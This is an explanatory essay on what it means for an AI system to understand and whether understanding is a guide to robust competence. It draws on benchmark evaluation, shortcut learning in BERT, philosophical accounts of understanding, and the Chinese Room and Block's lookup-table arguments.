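# What it means for an AI system to understand, and whether understanding is a guide to robust competence

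## What is being asked when someone asks whether an AI system understands?

Understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another. A doctor who understands a disease can connect its causes with its symptoms and treatments. Philosophers have long asked whether a machine can understand in this sense. The question became practical with the spread of large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and can then converse, write code or suggest a diagnosis. Users have to decide how far to rely on these systems, often in cases unlike any that someone has checked.

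Suppose a doctor wants help with an unusual case and can consult one of two AI models, both of which scored 95% on the same test of medical diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, use a case like this to argue that such a score is too coarse to distinguish a trustworthy model from an untrustworthy one. One model may have reached 95% by connecting symptoms with the diseases that produce them, the other by matching superficial features of how test cases are written. Because this patient's case is unusual, the two models may give different diagnoses. Records of how each model did on similar patients would be of limited help, because which patients count as similar depends on what disease this one has, which the doctor doesn't yet know.

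The doctor wants robust competence, which is the stable ability to succeed at a kind of task across varied conditions, including unfamiliar ones. Its opposite is brittleness, where a system succeeds under familiar conditions but fails unpredictably when they change. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) propose that people care about understanding largely because it is a usable proxy for robust competence and is easier to check. It is much less clear whether the proxy still works for AI systems.

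### What a test score measures

Systems with equal scores can have different abilities because of how developers build and test them. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the computer scientist Stratos Idreos gives the example of a network that learns to find tumours. Its developers feed it hundreds of medical images with tumours and hundreds without, then test whether it classifies a new image correctly.

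A language model is first trained to predict hidden text, usually the next token, which may be a whole word or part of one. Given "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that came next in the original text. Nobody writes the rules of grammar or the facts of medicine into the network. It picked up whatever it has of either because that improved its predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls this stage pre-training. In a second stage, post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify.

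To find out what the network has learned, developers test it on data they kept out of training. A benchmark is a standard test, usually a fixed set of tasks that anyone can use to compare systems. Generalization is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. A benchmark measures generalization only if its questions have not leaked into that data. If they have, a problem researchers call data contamination, the score partly reflects memorization.

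Even a clean test can be too easy. If the test images come from the same hospitals and machines as the training images, a high score is weak evidence that the system will work at a clinic with an older scanner and a different mix of patients. This difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it now meets is called a distribution shift. A system that handles one shift may still fail on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compares one language model's results on several unfamiliar sets of sentence pairs. After allowing for the model's performance on familiar data, it reports no clear trend in whether success on one set goes with success on another.

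A system that fails after a shift may have been relying on a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on familiar cases without tracking what makes them right. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe an example from a benchmark where each item contained a short argument and two statements, and the task was to pick the statement that fitted the argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life; the two statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, an early language model, did almost as well as humans. Then a research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right answer regardless of the argument. When researchers altered the dataset so that these words no longer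 helped, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

The worry remains for later models, which are larger and far more capable than BERT. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that a larger network can encode subtler correlations, including ones that no human reader would notice. Developers could look for shortcuts by varying the questions and checking whether the answers stay correct. But according to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a post in Melanie Mitchell's newsletter, most studies of benchmark performance report only accuracy, so a system that gets "the right answer for the wrong reason" passes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

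### Knowledge, competence and experience

If the score cannot answer the doctor's question, a natural next question is whether the model understands the disease. The word "understands" is easy to confuse with several related terms.

Understanding is more than knowledge of isolated facts. Queloz and Beckmann compare a novice driver with a mechanic. The driver knows to pull over if the temperature gauge is in the red. The mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid has to circulate to keep the engine from overheating, and that a faulty thermostat can block the circulation. Both will stop the car, but only the mechanic can work out which repair will help, or what would happen if a different part failed, because the mechanic's facts are connected.

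Competence concerns what someone succeeds in doing, whereas understanding concerns how their mind is organized. A student may get full marks in an exam by memorizing the answers to old papers, while a classmate gets the same marks by working the problems out. The marks don't show this difference, but the students' answers to a new kind of problem soon will. Competence can also be robust without resting mainly on understanding. Queloz and Beckmann's example is Achilles, who wins his battles chiefly through strength, speed and reflexes.

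One can ask whether a system understands falling bodies without first settling whether it has conscious experience. People sometimes feel that they understand a lecture, then get stuck on the first exercise because they don't. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, cite this mismatch as a reason to doubt that the feeling could be the basis of understanding. Some philosophers would still require experience for understanding subjects such as love or grief.

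### A system, a target and a sense of the word

Even with these related ideas set aside, the question remains vague. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, Mitchell and Krakauer report, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. Each respondent had to decide what that sense was, so it is hard to know what the two groups disagreed about.

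Chen and colleagues propose treating understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T. To assess any claim that "S understands T", one must first specify the system, the target and the relation. They distinguish four levels at which to specify the system, each with a human counterpart.

| Level | What it covers | Question about a machine | Question about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | A core technique or architecture, before anyone builds and trains a particular instance | Do large language models understand language? | Do human beings understand language? |
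| Trained system | One or more base systems, built, trained and then frozen | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? | Do graduates of a certain language institute understand English? |
| Embedded system | A trained system with access to resources while it runs, such as the internet, software tools or a person's instructions | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems, with a person prompting it step by step? | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand first-order logic? |
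| Distributed system | Several trained systems or resources taken together as one unit | Do GPT-4 and the person prompting it, as a unit, understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

(A base system in this sense is not what engineers call a base model. The latter is a particular network fresh from pre-training, so it belongs in the second row.)

The levels matter because people often use evidence from one level to support a claim about another. A test of one trained model cannot show what all language models can or cannot do. The difference between the second and third rows also matters in everyday use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. If ChatGPT correctly answers a question about tax law after searching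 the web, that shows what the whole product can do, and the model alone might have failed. Some products also choose a different internal model depending on the query, without telling the user. Chen and colleagues concede that this blurs the line between trained and distributed systems, and that an outside researcher may have to settle for whatever level is accessible.

Claims about understanding should be just as careful about their target, the thing the system is said to understand. "Language" could mean the meanings of words or the syntax of English, and a system might do well on one and badly on the other. Understanding a programming language may also differ in kind from understanding a person. Researchers usually name a target much wider than their test. For example, they give a model a few hundred reasoning puzzles and draw a conclusion about reasoning in general.

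The sense of "understand" is the hardest of the three to pin down. The forum post *Whether LLMs "understand" anything is mostly a terminological dispute* separates four claims that people confuse. The first and weakest is that a network's weights encode a procedure that represents the thing in question. The second is that the weights encode a general reasoning ability that can model many unrelated things. The third adds to this ability that the network distinguishes its picture of the world from the world itself, and the fourth instead adds that it can think slowly, explicitly and step by step. Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it understands if one means the first claim and the other means the fourth.

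Evidence can help settle whether an AI system understands once the word "understands" is defined. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) offers a definition that readers may reject but can at least examine. It holds that a system understands a property of its target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable prediction. The paper concludes that current networks often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

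Chen and colleagues sort existing proposals into two families, and Freeborn's definition leans towards one of them. On model-based accounts, understanding means having the right internal components, such as representations or algorithms whose structure matches that of the target. On ability-based accounts, it means being able to do certain things, such as predict, solve problems or answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Some philosophers add requirements about a system's history or experience to accounts of either kind.

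Both families rely on a distinction between what constitutes understanding and what is only evidence of it. A high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, while the raised body temperature is the fever. Someone who holds a model-based account has to treat every test result as only evidence, like the thermometer reading. Someone who holds an ability-based account can say that successful performance, if it is broad enough, is the understanding, and that looking inside the network only helps predict how far the performance will extend.

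### Two systems for falling objects

Chen and colleagues bring out the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a table of observations: so far in one second, so far in two, and so on. EQUATION computes the distance from a formula of Newtonian physics,

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula describes an idealized fall without air resistance, whereas LOOK-UP's entries record real falls.

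For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 0.5 × 9.8 × 6.25, or about 30.6 metres. If LOOK-UP's table has entries only for whole seconds, it has nothing to return. One could patch it by averaging the neighbouring entries. Ignoring air resistance, these are 19.6 metres for two seconds and 44.1 for three, which average to about 31.9, more than a metre too far. The average is too high because distance grows with the square of time, which the table does not state as a rule. Averaging also fails past the last entry, where there is no later entry to use.

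Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on all of this and still disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark thinks that performing well on the test is at least part of understanding, and so prefers LOOK-UP. Dr Decode treats the test as indirect evidence of understanding and prefers EQUATION for its internal structure. A model-based account directly supports Dr Decode, because EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP does not. It would do so even for cases where both programs gave identical answers.

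Someone who holds an ability-based account need not agree with Dr Benchmark, however, because the answer depends on which ability they mean. LOOK-UP is better at answering the questions on this test, but EQUATION is better at predicting falls in general, including for times not in the table, and a small change to the test would show this in the scores. Suppose that every question on the original test was about a whole second in the table, and that EQUATION is as accurate between the entries as on them. LOOK-UP then loses its lead once about one question in twelve falls between entries. If half of them do, its score drops to about 42%, while EQUATION stays at 76%.

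So both accounts can favour EQUATION, for different reasons. Someone with an ability-based account still has to decide how broad an ability the evidence supports. EQUATION's success with a steel ball in a vacuum would not justify saying it understands falling objects in general, since its formula would be badly wrong about a feather in air. Someone with a model-based account has to show that the internal structure affects the system's behaviour. Chen and colleagues note that people would hesitate to credit someone with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if they commonly misapplied it, even if a brain scan found the law encoded in their brain.

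Anyone can see how LOOK-UP and EQUATION produce their answers by reading the programs, but a trained network can't be read this way. Its developers chose the training data and task, but the procedure that produces its answers is spread over billions of weights that nobody set by hand. That procedure may resemble the table for some questions and the formula for others.

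## What kind of state is understanding, according to philosophers?

Philosophers have mostly developed their accounts of understanding for people. They usually start from the old idea that to understand is to grasp connections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several scholars think "understanding" translates the Greek word *episteme* better than the usual "knowledge", because Plato and Aristotle attributed *episteme* to people who saw a subject as a system or grasped its causes. Later epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, concentrated on single beliefs, and understanding became a central topic again only at the end of the twentieth century.

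Philosophers disagree about what the connections link. Jonathan Kvanvig, whose 2003 book *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* helped revive the topic, describes them as explanatory and conceptual links between the pieces of information a person has. Wayne Riggs likewise appeals to coherence, the way a person's beliefs support one another. *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (Grimm, 2014) places the connections in the world. On this view, a person primarily understands the causal relationships themselves, rather than propositions about them.

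The choice matters for new cases because beliefs can support one another even if all of them are false. A conspiracy theorist may have an answer to every question and still predict badly. Kvanvig avoids counting this as understanding by requiring the beliefs to be true. Grimm doesn't need this requirement, because nobody can grasp a dependence that doesn't exist.

Another epistemologist, John Greco, distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. A visitor who studies a good map of Midtown Manhattan comes to understand the streets, which are the object. The map and the mental picture the visitor forms from it are vehicles. The internal models in model-based accounts are also vehicles. As with a map, one can ask whether they are accurate and whether their owner can use them.

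### Can someone understand without knowing?

Many philosophers of science take understanding to be a kind of knowledge, usually knowledge of causes. Several epistemologists disagree, and their best-known argument is about luck. A true belief does not count as knowledge if the person is right only by accident, even if she has good reasons for it. (Philosophers call these Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier's 1963 examples.) Kvanvig argues that a person can still understand something when she is right by this kind of luck.

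*Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) examines Kvanvig's main example, in which a reader picks up a history of how the Comanches came to dominate the southern plains. The book is accurate, but most other books on the topic are full of errors, and she could as easily have picked up one of those. Kvanvig thinks she doesn't know what she has read, because she is right by luck. But he thinks she understands it, because she has true information and sees how it fits together. He later gave a more extreme example, in which the book itself is full of mistakes and the reader's dyslexia happens to turn every one of them into a truth.

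Pritchard, in *Understanding*, allows less luck than this and holds that a core kind of understanding is incompatible with Gettier-style accidents. In one of his examples, a man whose house has burned down asks a fire officer why. The officer correctly blames faulty wiring, but the man could easily have asked someone else who would have misled him. Pritchard calls this environmental luck, because the officer is a good source and the problem lies only in the man's surroundings. He thinks the man understands why the house burned down but doesn't know why it did. If a liar had invented the same story and it happened to be true, the man would have neither understood nor known why the house burned down.

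Grimm objects that luck undermines understanding just as it undermines knowledge. In his example, Becky sees a chestnut break apart as a blacksmith's hammer hits it, and she correctly concludes that the blow shattered it. But the blacksmith normally heats the anvil until the chestnuts burst by themselves, and for fun he times his hammer to graze them just as they do. Today the blow broke the chestnut only because he forgot to heat the anvil. If Becky would have been wrong 99 times out of 100, Grimm argues, it seems odd to say that she understands why this chestnut broke.

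Grimm asks how the Comanche book's author got the information. If the author guessed, or generalized from a single example, then the author doesn't understand the Comanches' success, even if the guess is correct, and it is hard to see how a reader could get from the book an understanding that its author lacks. If the author did careful research and only the neighbouring books are bad, Grimm is willing to grant understanding, but he would then grant knowledge too. He borrows John Hawthorne's case of six children who each take one of six books at random, only one of which correctly gives Vienna as the capital of Austria. When Hawthorne asks people which child knows the capital, they name the one who read "Vienna". They become less sure if that child has just believed 20 other books full of falsehoods. Grimm finds that they then also become less willing to credit someone with understanding.

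| Where the information comes from | Kvanvig | Pritchard | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable source among other reliable ones | Understanding and knowledge | Understanding and knowledge | Understanding and knowledge |
| A reliable source among unreliable ones | Understanding without knowledge | Understanding without knowledge | Both or neither, depending on the details |
| An unreliable source that is right by chance | Understanding without knowledge | Neither | Neither |

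In *Understanding and Knowing*, Sliwa (2014) defends the stronger claim that people understand why something happened exactly when they know why it happened. One argument is that it sounds contradictory to say that a surgeon understands why a drug works but doesn't know why it works. Another is that people often gain knowledge from lucky evidence. A doctor about to make the wrong diagnosis might notice a faint rash only because the patient happens to hold out a hand at the right angle. Few people would deny that the doctor then knows what the disease is. If knowledge can survive this much luck, then the fact that understanding survives luck in Pritchard's cases is no reason to separate the two.

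In *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, Palmira replies to Sliwa that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Ross (2018) offers a counterexample to the view that understanding is just a body of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments on people's judgments have given mixed support to the idea that someone can understand something even if they got it right by luck.

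The dispute matters less for success in new cases than one might expect. Kvanvig's lucky reader and someone who read the same book in a trustworthy library have the same true beliefs and see the same connections, so they should do equally well on any new question that those beliefs settle. They will differ when they need more information, because the lucky reader is likely to go back to the same bad shelf. Becky has a similar problem. Her explanation is correct for one chestnut, but her way of arriving at it will mislead her about the next. Kvanvig's conditions therefore support success in using information one already has, while Grimm's also require a dependable way of getting it.

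### What is grasping?

Someone can also know the correct explanation and still seem not to understand. Grimm imagines that the gauges in his old Volkswagen have gone dead and a mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. He now has excellent reason to believe that the switch is the cause, but no idea how a switch could do that. More beliefs of the same kind may not help, since a student can accept every line of a proof on the teacher's word and still not see why the theorem follows. Grimm concludes that grasping a connection takes more than agreeing that it exists. He still counts grasping as a form of belief, but a richer one, like seeing for oneself that 2 + 2 = 4 rather than hearing it from an authority.

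To say what the richer state involves, he turns to James Woodward's work on causal explanation. A person who grasps a connection can answer "what if things had been different?" questions. The formula for falling objects shows what such questions ask for. In 2.5 seconds on Earth, ignoring the air, an object falls about 30.6 metres. To find out what would have happened on the Moon, one replaces the Earth's 9.8 metres per second squared with the Moon's 1.6:

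d = 0.5 × 1.6 × 2.5² = 5 metres

Someone who had only memorized distances measured on Earth could not work this out. Grimm adds that this ability would explain why people value understanding, since anyone who can tell what an outcome depends on is well placed to change it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later work in which Grimm compares what a person grasps to a map with arrows between variables. On one such map, arrows run from Z to S and from S to both R and X. Changing Z changes S, which changes R and X, but changing R directly leaves the other variables as they were, because no arrow leads out of R. A list of the variables' usual values would not show that changing R leaves X unchanged, since the two may always rise and fall together. To use the map, a person has to be able to imagine setting one variable and work out what follows.

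According to Alison Hills, someone who understands why a claim is true can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons. They can also do this in other, similar cases. She calls this cognitive control. A person may accept on someone's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a vague sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. They would struggle to say whether the same reason applies to lending money, or to helping a neighbour who is comfortably off.

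Henk de Regt calls a scientific theory intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. In the kinetic theory, for example, a gas consists of molecules in motion. A physicist who finds this theory intelligible can see that heating a sealed container of gas will raise the pressure, because the molecules will move faster and strike the walls harder and more often. A theory may be intelligible to one scientist and not to another, since intelligibility depends on the scientist's skill as well as on the theory.

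All these accounts make some success in new cases part of understanding, but they leave open how much. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, requires that a person be able to form rational intentions from an explanation "across a range of conceivable conditions", which is closer to robust competence than success in Hills's similar cases. But the range can be narrow, and a person who answers every question correctly inside it may go wrong just outside. The abilities are also mainly intellectual, so a physicist who can say how a bicycle would behave with smaller wheels may still be unable to ride one.

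### Is an explanation enough?

Kareem Khalifa thinks philosophers have made grasping more mysterious than it is. For him, to understand why something happened is to know a correct explanation of it, so a good theory of explanation and a good theory of knowledge are enough to account for understanding. He agrees that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", because scientists already use them when they test an explanation against its rivals and drop those that fail. Emily Sullivan similarly argues that sensitivity to how things might have been is not unique to understanding, since knowledge in general requires it too. For example, a person knows that a traffic light is red only if they would have noticed had it been green.

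On Khalifa's view, success in new cases is better seen as a consequence of understanding than as part of it. A correct explanation of why one engine overheated is usually relevant to other engines, and someone who knows it can normally apply it to them. Which new cases they can handle depends on what the explanation covers.

Michael Strevens agrees that there is no understanding without explanation, but he thinks understanding takes more than knowing that the explanation is correct. A person must also grasp directly how its parts fit together, which the Volkswagen owner and the student with the proof both fail to do. Strevens models an explanation as a deductive argument whose steps mirror a causal process. Someone who sees why the conclusion must follow from the premises also sees how the cause brings about its effect. A person who can follow the argument should usually be able to change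 a premise and work out how that affects the conclusion.

Sliwa tries to explain understanding without appealing to grasping, using another of Pritchard's cases. A father tells his young son that faulty wiring burned down their house. The boy now seems to know why it burned down but not to understand why. Sliwa replies that the father knows more than the boy. The father already knows that frayed cables give off sparks, that electric heaters can set fire to curtains and that some people burn their houses for the insurance money, so hearing "faulty wiring" lets him rule out a heater, a cigarette and a fraud. The boy may be able to rule out only that someone started the fire on purpose. If he has no idea what faulty wiring is, he knows only that the sentence is true, so he doesn't know why the house burned down either.

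This disagreement is about whether someone could have all the relevant knowledge and still be unable to use it. Grimm's student looks like such a person, but Sliwa can answer that the student knows only that certain sentences are true. It would be hard to decide between these descriptions by watching the student, because both predict that the student will fail to prove a slightly different theorem. Both also suggest that someone who can repeat an explanation but cannot do anything else with it will probably not cope with a new case.

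Philosophers sometimes apply this thought to machines. Big Questions Online's *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?* argues that Watson, an IBM computer built to answer quiz questions, had no grasp of what made its answers correct. Accounts that define understanding as knowledge face a further difficulty, because knowledge normally requires belief and, as Chen and colleagues point out, it is controversial whether current AI systems believe anything. They suggest that these accounts could instead refer to other internal representations with the same causal or explanatory content.

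### Must understanding be true?

Linda Zagzebski holds that understanding is transparent, so that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. Grimm answers with the example of a broken refrigerator. Someone finds it warm, notices that the cord is unplugged and takes this to be the reason. In fact a short circuit broke the refrigerator, and another person then unplugged it for fear of fire. The mistaken explanation may feel exactly like a correct one, but it will fail in practice, because plugging the refrigerator back in won't cool the food.

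Philosophers call an account of understanding factive if it requires the relevant beliefs to be true. The hardest cases for factive accounts are idealizations, the deliberate simplifications that scientists use in their models. The ideal gas law is a standard example:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. If the temperature stays the same, halving the volume doubles the pressure, a regularity known as Boyle's law. The model behind the equation leaves out the forces that molecules exert on one another at a distance, so it is false of every real gas. Yet it seems to help people understand why gases behave as they do.

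Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding does not have to be true throughout. She compares an idealization to a paint sample, which may differ slightly from jonquil yellow and still give a customer access to that shade because it exemplifies the colour well enough. The gas law similarly exemplifies certain features of real gases. Angela Potochnik reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that so many causes interact in any real system that scientists have to pick out the patterns that interest them, and in doing so they misrepresent the rest.

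Strevens defends the importance of truth. In his view, an idealization draws attention to the factors that make a difference to the outcome. For example, the long-range forces between molecules are so weak in the relevant conditions that setting them to zero does not affect the derivation of Boyle's law. A physicist who sets them to zero makes a false assumption, but in effect conveys the truth that they don't matter here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Potochnik and Strevens may disagree less than they appear to, because Potochnik wants to explain the behaviour of a particular gas in a container, and Strevens the more abstract fact that the gas expanded.

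Both sides can accept that a partly false model supports success in new cases, but only within limits. At high enough pressure or low enough temperature, the forces between a gas's molecules begin to matter and the ideal gas law gives wrong answers. A student who knows why the model leaves those forces out has some reason to expect this, while one who takes the model to be literally true does not. Elgin can make the same point in her own terms, since using a paint sample well requires knowing which of its features to ignore, such as the card it is made of.

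### What makes one person's understanding deeper?

Understanding comes in degrees, and some apparent disagreements about whether a person understands may be about how much they understand. Bradford Skow denies that someone understands why litmus paper turned red if they know that acid was responsible but not how it had this effect. Grimm thinks that if understanding always required knowing the mechanism, most everyday understanding would not count. People seem to understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, even if they know no chemistry. A middle position is that they understand a little, enough to know to stop chopping. Someone who also knows that a cut onion releases an irritating vapour understands more. They can work out that goggles or a fan might help, and will not expect the same trouble from a boiled onion.

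How much someone must grasp to count as understanding something also depends on the setting. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) gives the example of why the Earth orbits the Sun. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may count as understanding this in a classroom. The child may not count as understanding it in an undergraduate seminar, where the standard is higher, but still has some understanding. An undergraduate who meets the seminar's standard may in turn not satisfy a panel of astrophysicists. Khalifa arranges such standards on a scale from minimal understanding, through everyday and typical scientific understanding, to an ideal.

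Wei turns the scale into a formal logic. The formula Uᵢⁿφ means that person i meets the nth standard for understanding why φ is true. At level 1 the person has some explanation of φ. Level 2 stands for ordinary understanding, which in Wei's earlier work requires a second explanation, of why the first one explains φ. The child who can only cite gravity is at level 1, while a student who can also say how gravity bends the Earth's path into an orbit is at level 2. Higher levels call for explanations that are more systematic or better integrated with the rest of science. Anyone who meets a higher standard also meets the lower ones for the same φ, and ideal understanding means meeting all of them:

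Uᵢ¹φ and Uᵢ²φ and Uᵢ³φ, and so on without end

The logic also gives each explanation a grade, which limits the level of understanding it can support. One rule covers explanations joined by "or". Suppose two explanations of a forest fire, one citing lightning and the other arson, both have grade 3. The combined explanation "lightning or arson" is available whenever either of them is, but its grade can be at most 2 because it doesn't specify which cause was at work. Someone who has only the combined explanation cannot tell whether a night patrol would have prevented the fire.

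Wei's logic does not determine what makes one standard higher than another. A higher standard might require an explanation that is more specific, fits better with other knowledge, or holds up better under changed conditions. Only the last of these directly concerns robust competence. Sliwa equates better understanding with more knowledge of the matter, and acknowledges that this requires a way to measure amounts of knowledge. On an account based on Woodward's questions, one person understands better than another if they can correctly answer more of them, over a wider range of changes.

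These measures can rank the same people differently. One mechanic may know every part of a single engine, while another knows less about any one engine but can diagnose most of the cars that come in. Wei always compares how well people understand a particular claim, so one mechanic may understand better why an engine overheats and the other why it stalls. Being told that somebody understands engines deeply is therefore weak evidence of how they will do with a new one, unless it is clear what kind of depth the speaker means.

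### Where robust competence fits in

None of these philosophers set out to define robust competence, so its place in each account is inferred from what the account requires. In the table below, "part" means that a person must be able to handle at least some new cases to count as understanding, though no account requires success under every unfamiliar condition. "Consequence" means that understanding normally enables a person to handle new cases but is not itself that ability. "Independent" means that a person could meet the account's conditions for understanding and still fail in new cases.

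| Account | What understanding consists in | Place of robust competence | What to expect in a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zagzebski | Consciously seeing how one's information hangs together | Independent | Success only if the picture happens to fit the world |
| Kvanvig | True beliefs, with a grasp of the links between them | Consequence | Success where those beliefs settle the question, but perhaps not in finding new information |
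| Sliwa | Knowing why | Consequence | More success the more the person knows about the matter |
| Khalifa | Knowing a correct explanation | Consequence | Success as far as the explanation reaches |
| Strevens | Directly apprehending how a correct explanation works | Consequence | Success while the factors left out still make no difference |
| Grimm, drawing on Woodward | Knowledge of real dependences, including the ability to answer what-if questions | Part | Success when the factors the person has grasped take new values |
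| Hills | Control over the link between reasons and conclusion | Part | Success in similar cases |
| de Regt | Being able to explain with a theory one finds intelligible | Part | A correct rough prediction, even without a calculation |
| Smith | Being able to form rational intentions from a successful explanation | Part | Sensible plans across a range of conditions |
| Elgin | A grasp of the subject, possibly through models that are partly false | Part | Success where the model's inaccuracies don't matter |

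## Can a system be fully competent and still not understand?

On nearly all of these accounts, a person who understands a subject can usually handle some new cases in it, but it doesn't follow that anything that handles those cases understands the subject. Several philosophers and linguists have described systems that answer as well as a person would, or nearly as well, and argued that these systems understand nothing. If such a system is possible, it might never fail because it lacks understanding, and the doctor choosing between two diagnostic models might have no reason to ask whether either one understands.

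### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself alone in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside send in sheets of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles. He follows the rules to identify each symbol by its shape and send back other Chinese symbols. He doesn't know that the sheets contain stories and questions about them, or that the symbols he sends back are answers. One story might be about a man who gets a burnt hamburger in a restaurant and storms out without paying, and the question might be whether he ate it. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that could answer questions like this. Searle supposes that his rulebook becomes so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

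The man in the room still doesn't understand a word of the stories. A computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it wouldn't understand them either, and that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his view, the missing property is intentionality, which means being about something. Someone who reads English takes the word "hamburger" to be about hamburgers, while the man sees the Chinese word only as a shape.

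Many people give the systems reply, which is that the whole system may understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. He is only one part of it, along with the rulebook and the scratch paper. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. A defender of the systems reply can say that there are now two systems in one head, and that the English-speaking one can't report on what the other understands. Searle objects that the only reason to believe in a second system that understands is that its answers are good, and that is the inference he is attacking. He is right that good answers alone don't prove understanding. But his reply assumes that no part of a person can understand something that the person doesn't, which the defender denies.

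Others think the room lacks a connection to the world. They imagine the program controlling a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that it can pick up a hamburger as well as answer questions about one. In response, Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes as before. He adds that anyone who makes the robot reply has conceded that handling symbols is not enough, since they also require causal contact with the world.

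More recent critics argue that language models don't work like Searle's rulebook. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* says they place words in a "semantic space", where words with related meanings lie close together. A simple version might plot animals by how deadly and how fast they are, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). A language model's space has thousands of dimensions. Searle's rulebook contains no such map, so Nonzero concludes that his argument fails for these models. This is a good objection to the idea that a program can only pair one symbol with another. But Searle made his claim about every formal program, and someone could do a language model's arithmetic by hand without learning what a tiger is. A reply to Searle therefore has to explain what makes the point (10, 10) stand for tigers.

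Searle's kind of understanding doesn't help predict competence. He stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so whatever the speaker has that the room lacks makes no difference to the answers. His verdict is also the same for every program, so it can't help the doctor choose between the two models. If he is right, neither model understands anything by running its program, however differently they reach their answers.

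### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block's argument, unlike Searle's, depends on how the program works. In 1981 Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacked the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. (By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, and philosophers often apply his argument to understanding.)

Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, such as an hour, and has to say which is which. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour of typing, so Block imagines that a huge team of programmers lists all those in which one side's contributions are sensible. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge then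 types C, and the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence. It can continue for the full hour, whatever the judge types. But programmers thought of every clever reply in advance, and Block credits the machine with "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that none of the brilliance in the games is his own.

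An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block gives a rough calculation himself. There are perhaps 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Suppose that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. His opponents could change the definition, so that a system counts as intelligent only if it responds sensibly without needing such explosive resources. Block regards this as surrender, since it makes intelligence depend partly on how a system produces its answers.

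Even with only one stored reply per input, a table that covered just two remarks by the judge would need 10³⁰ entries. A network with a trillion weights would have to store 10¹⁸ entries per weight. So a language model that copes with long and varied conversations can't be using a complete table. It must exploit regularities, and researchers have found evidence inside trained networks that they do more than retrieve text. The regularities may still be shallow, like the link between the word "not" and the right answer that BERT relied on.

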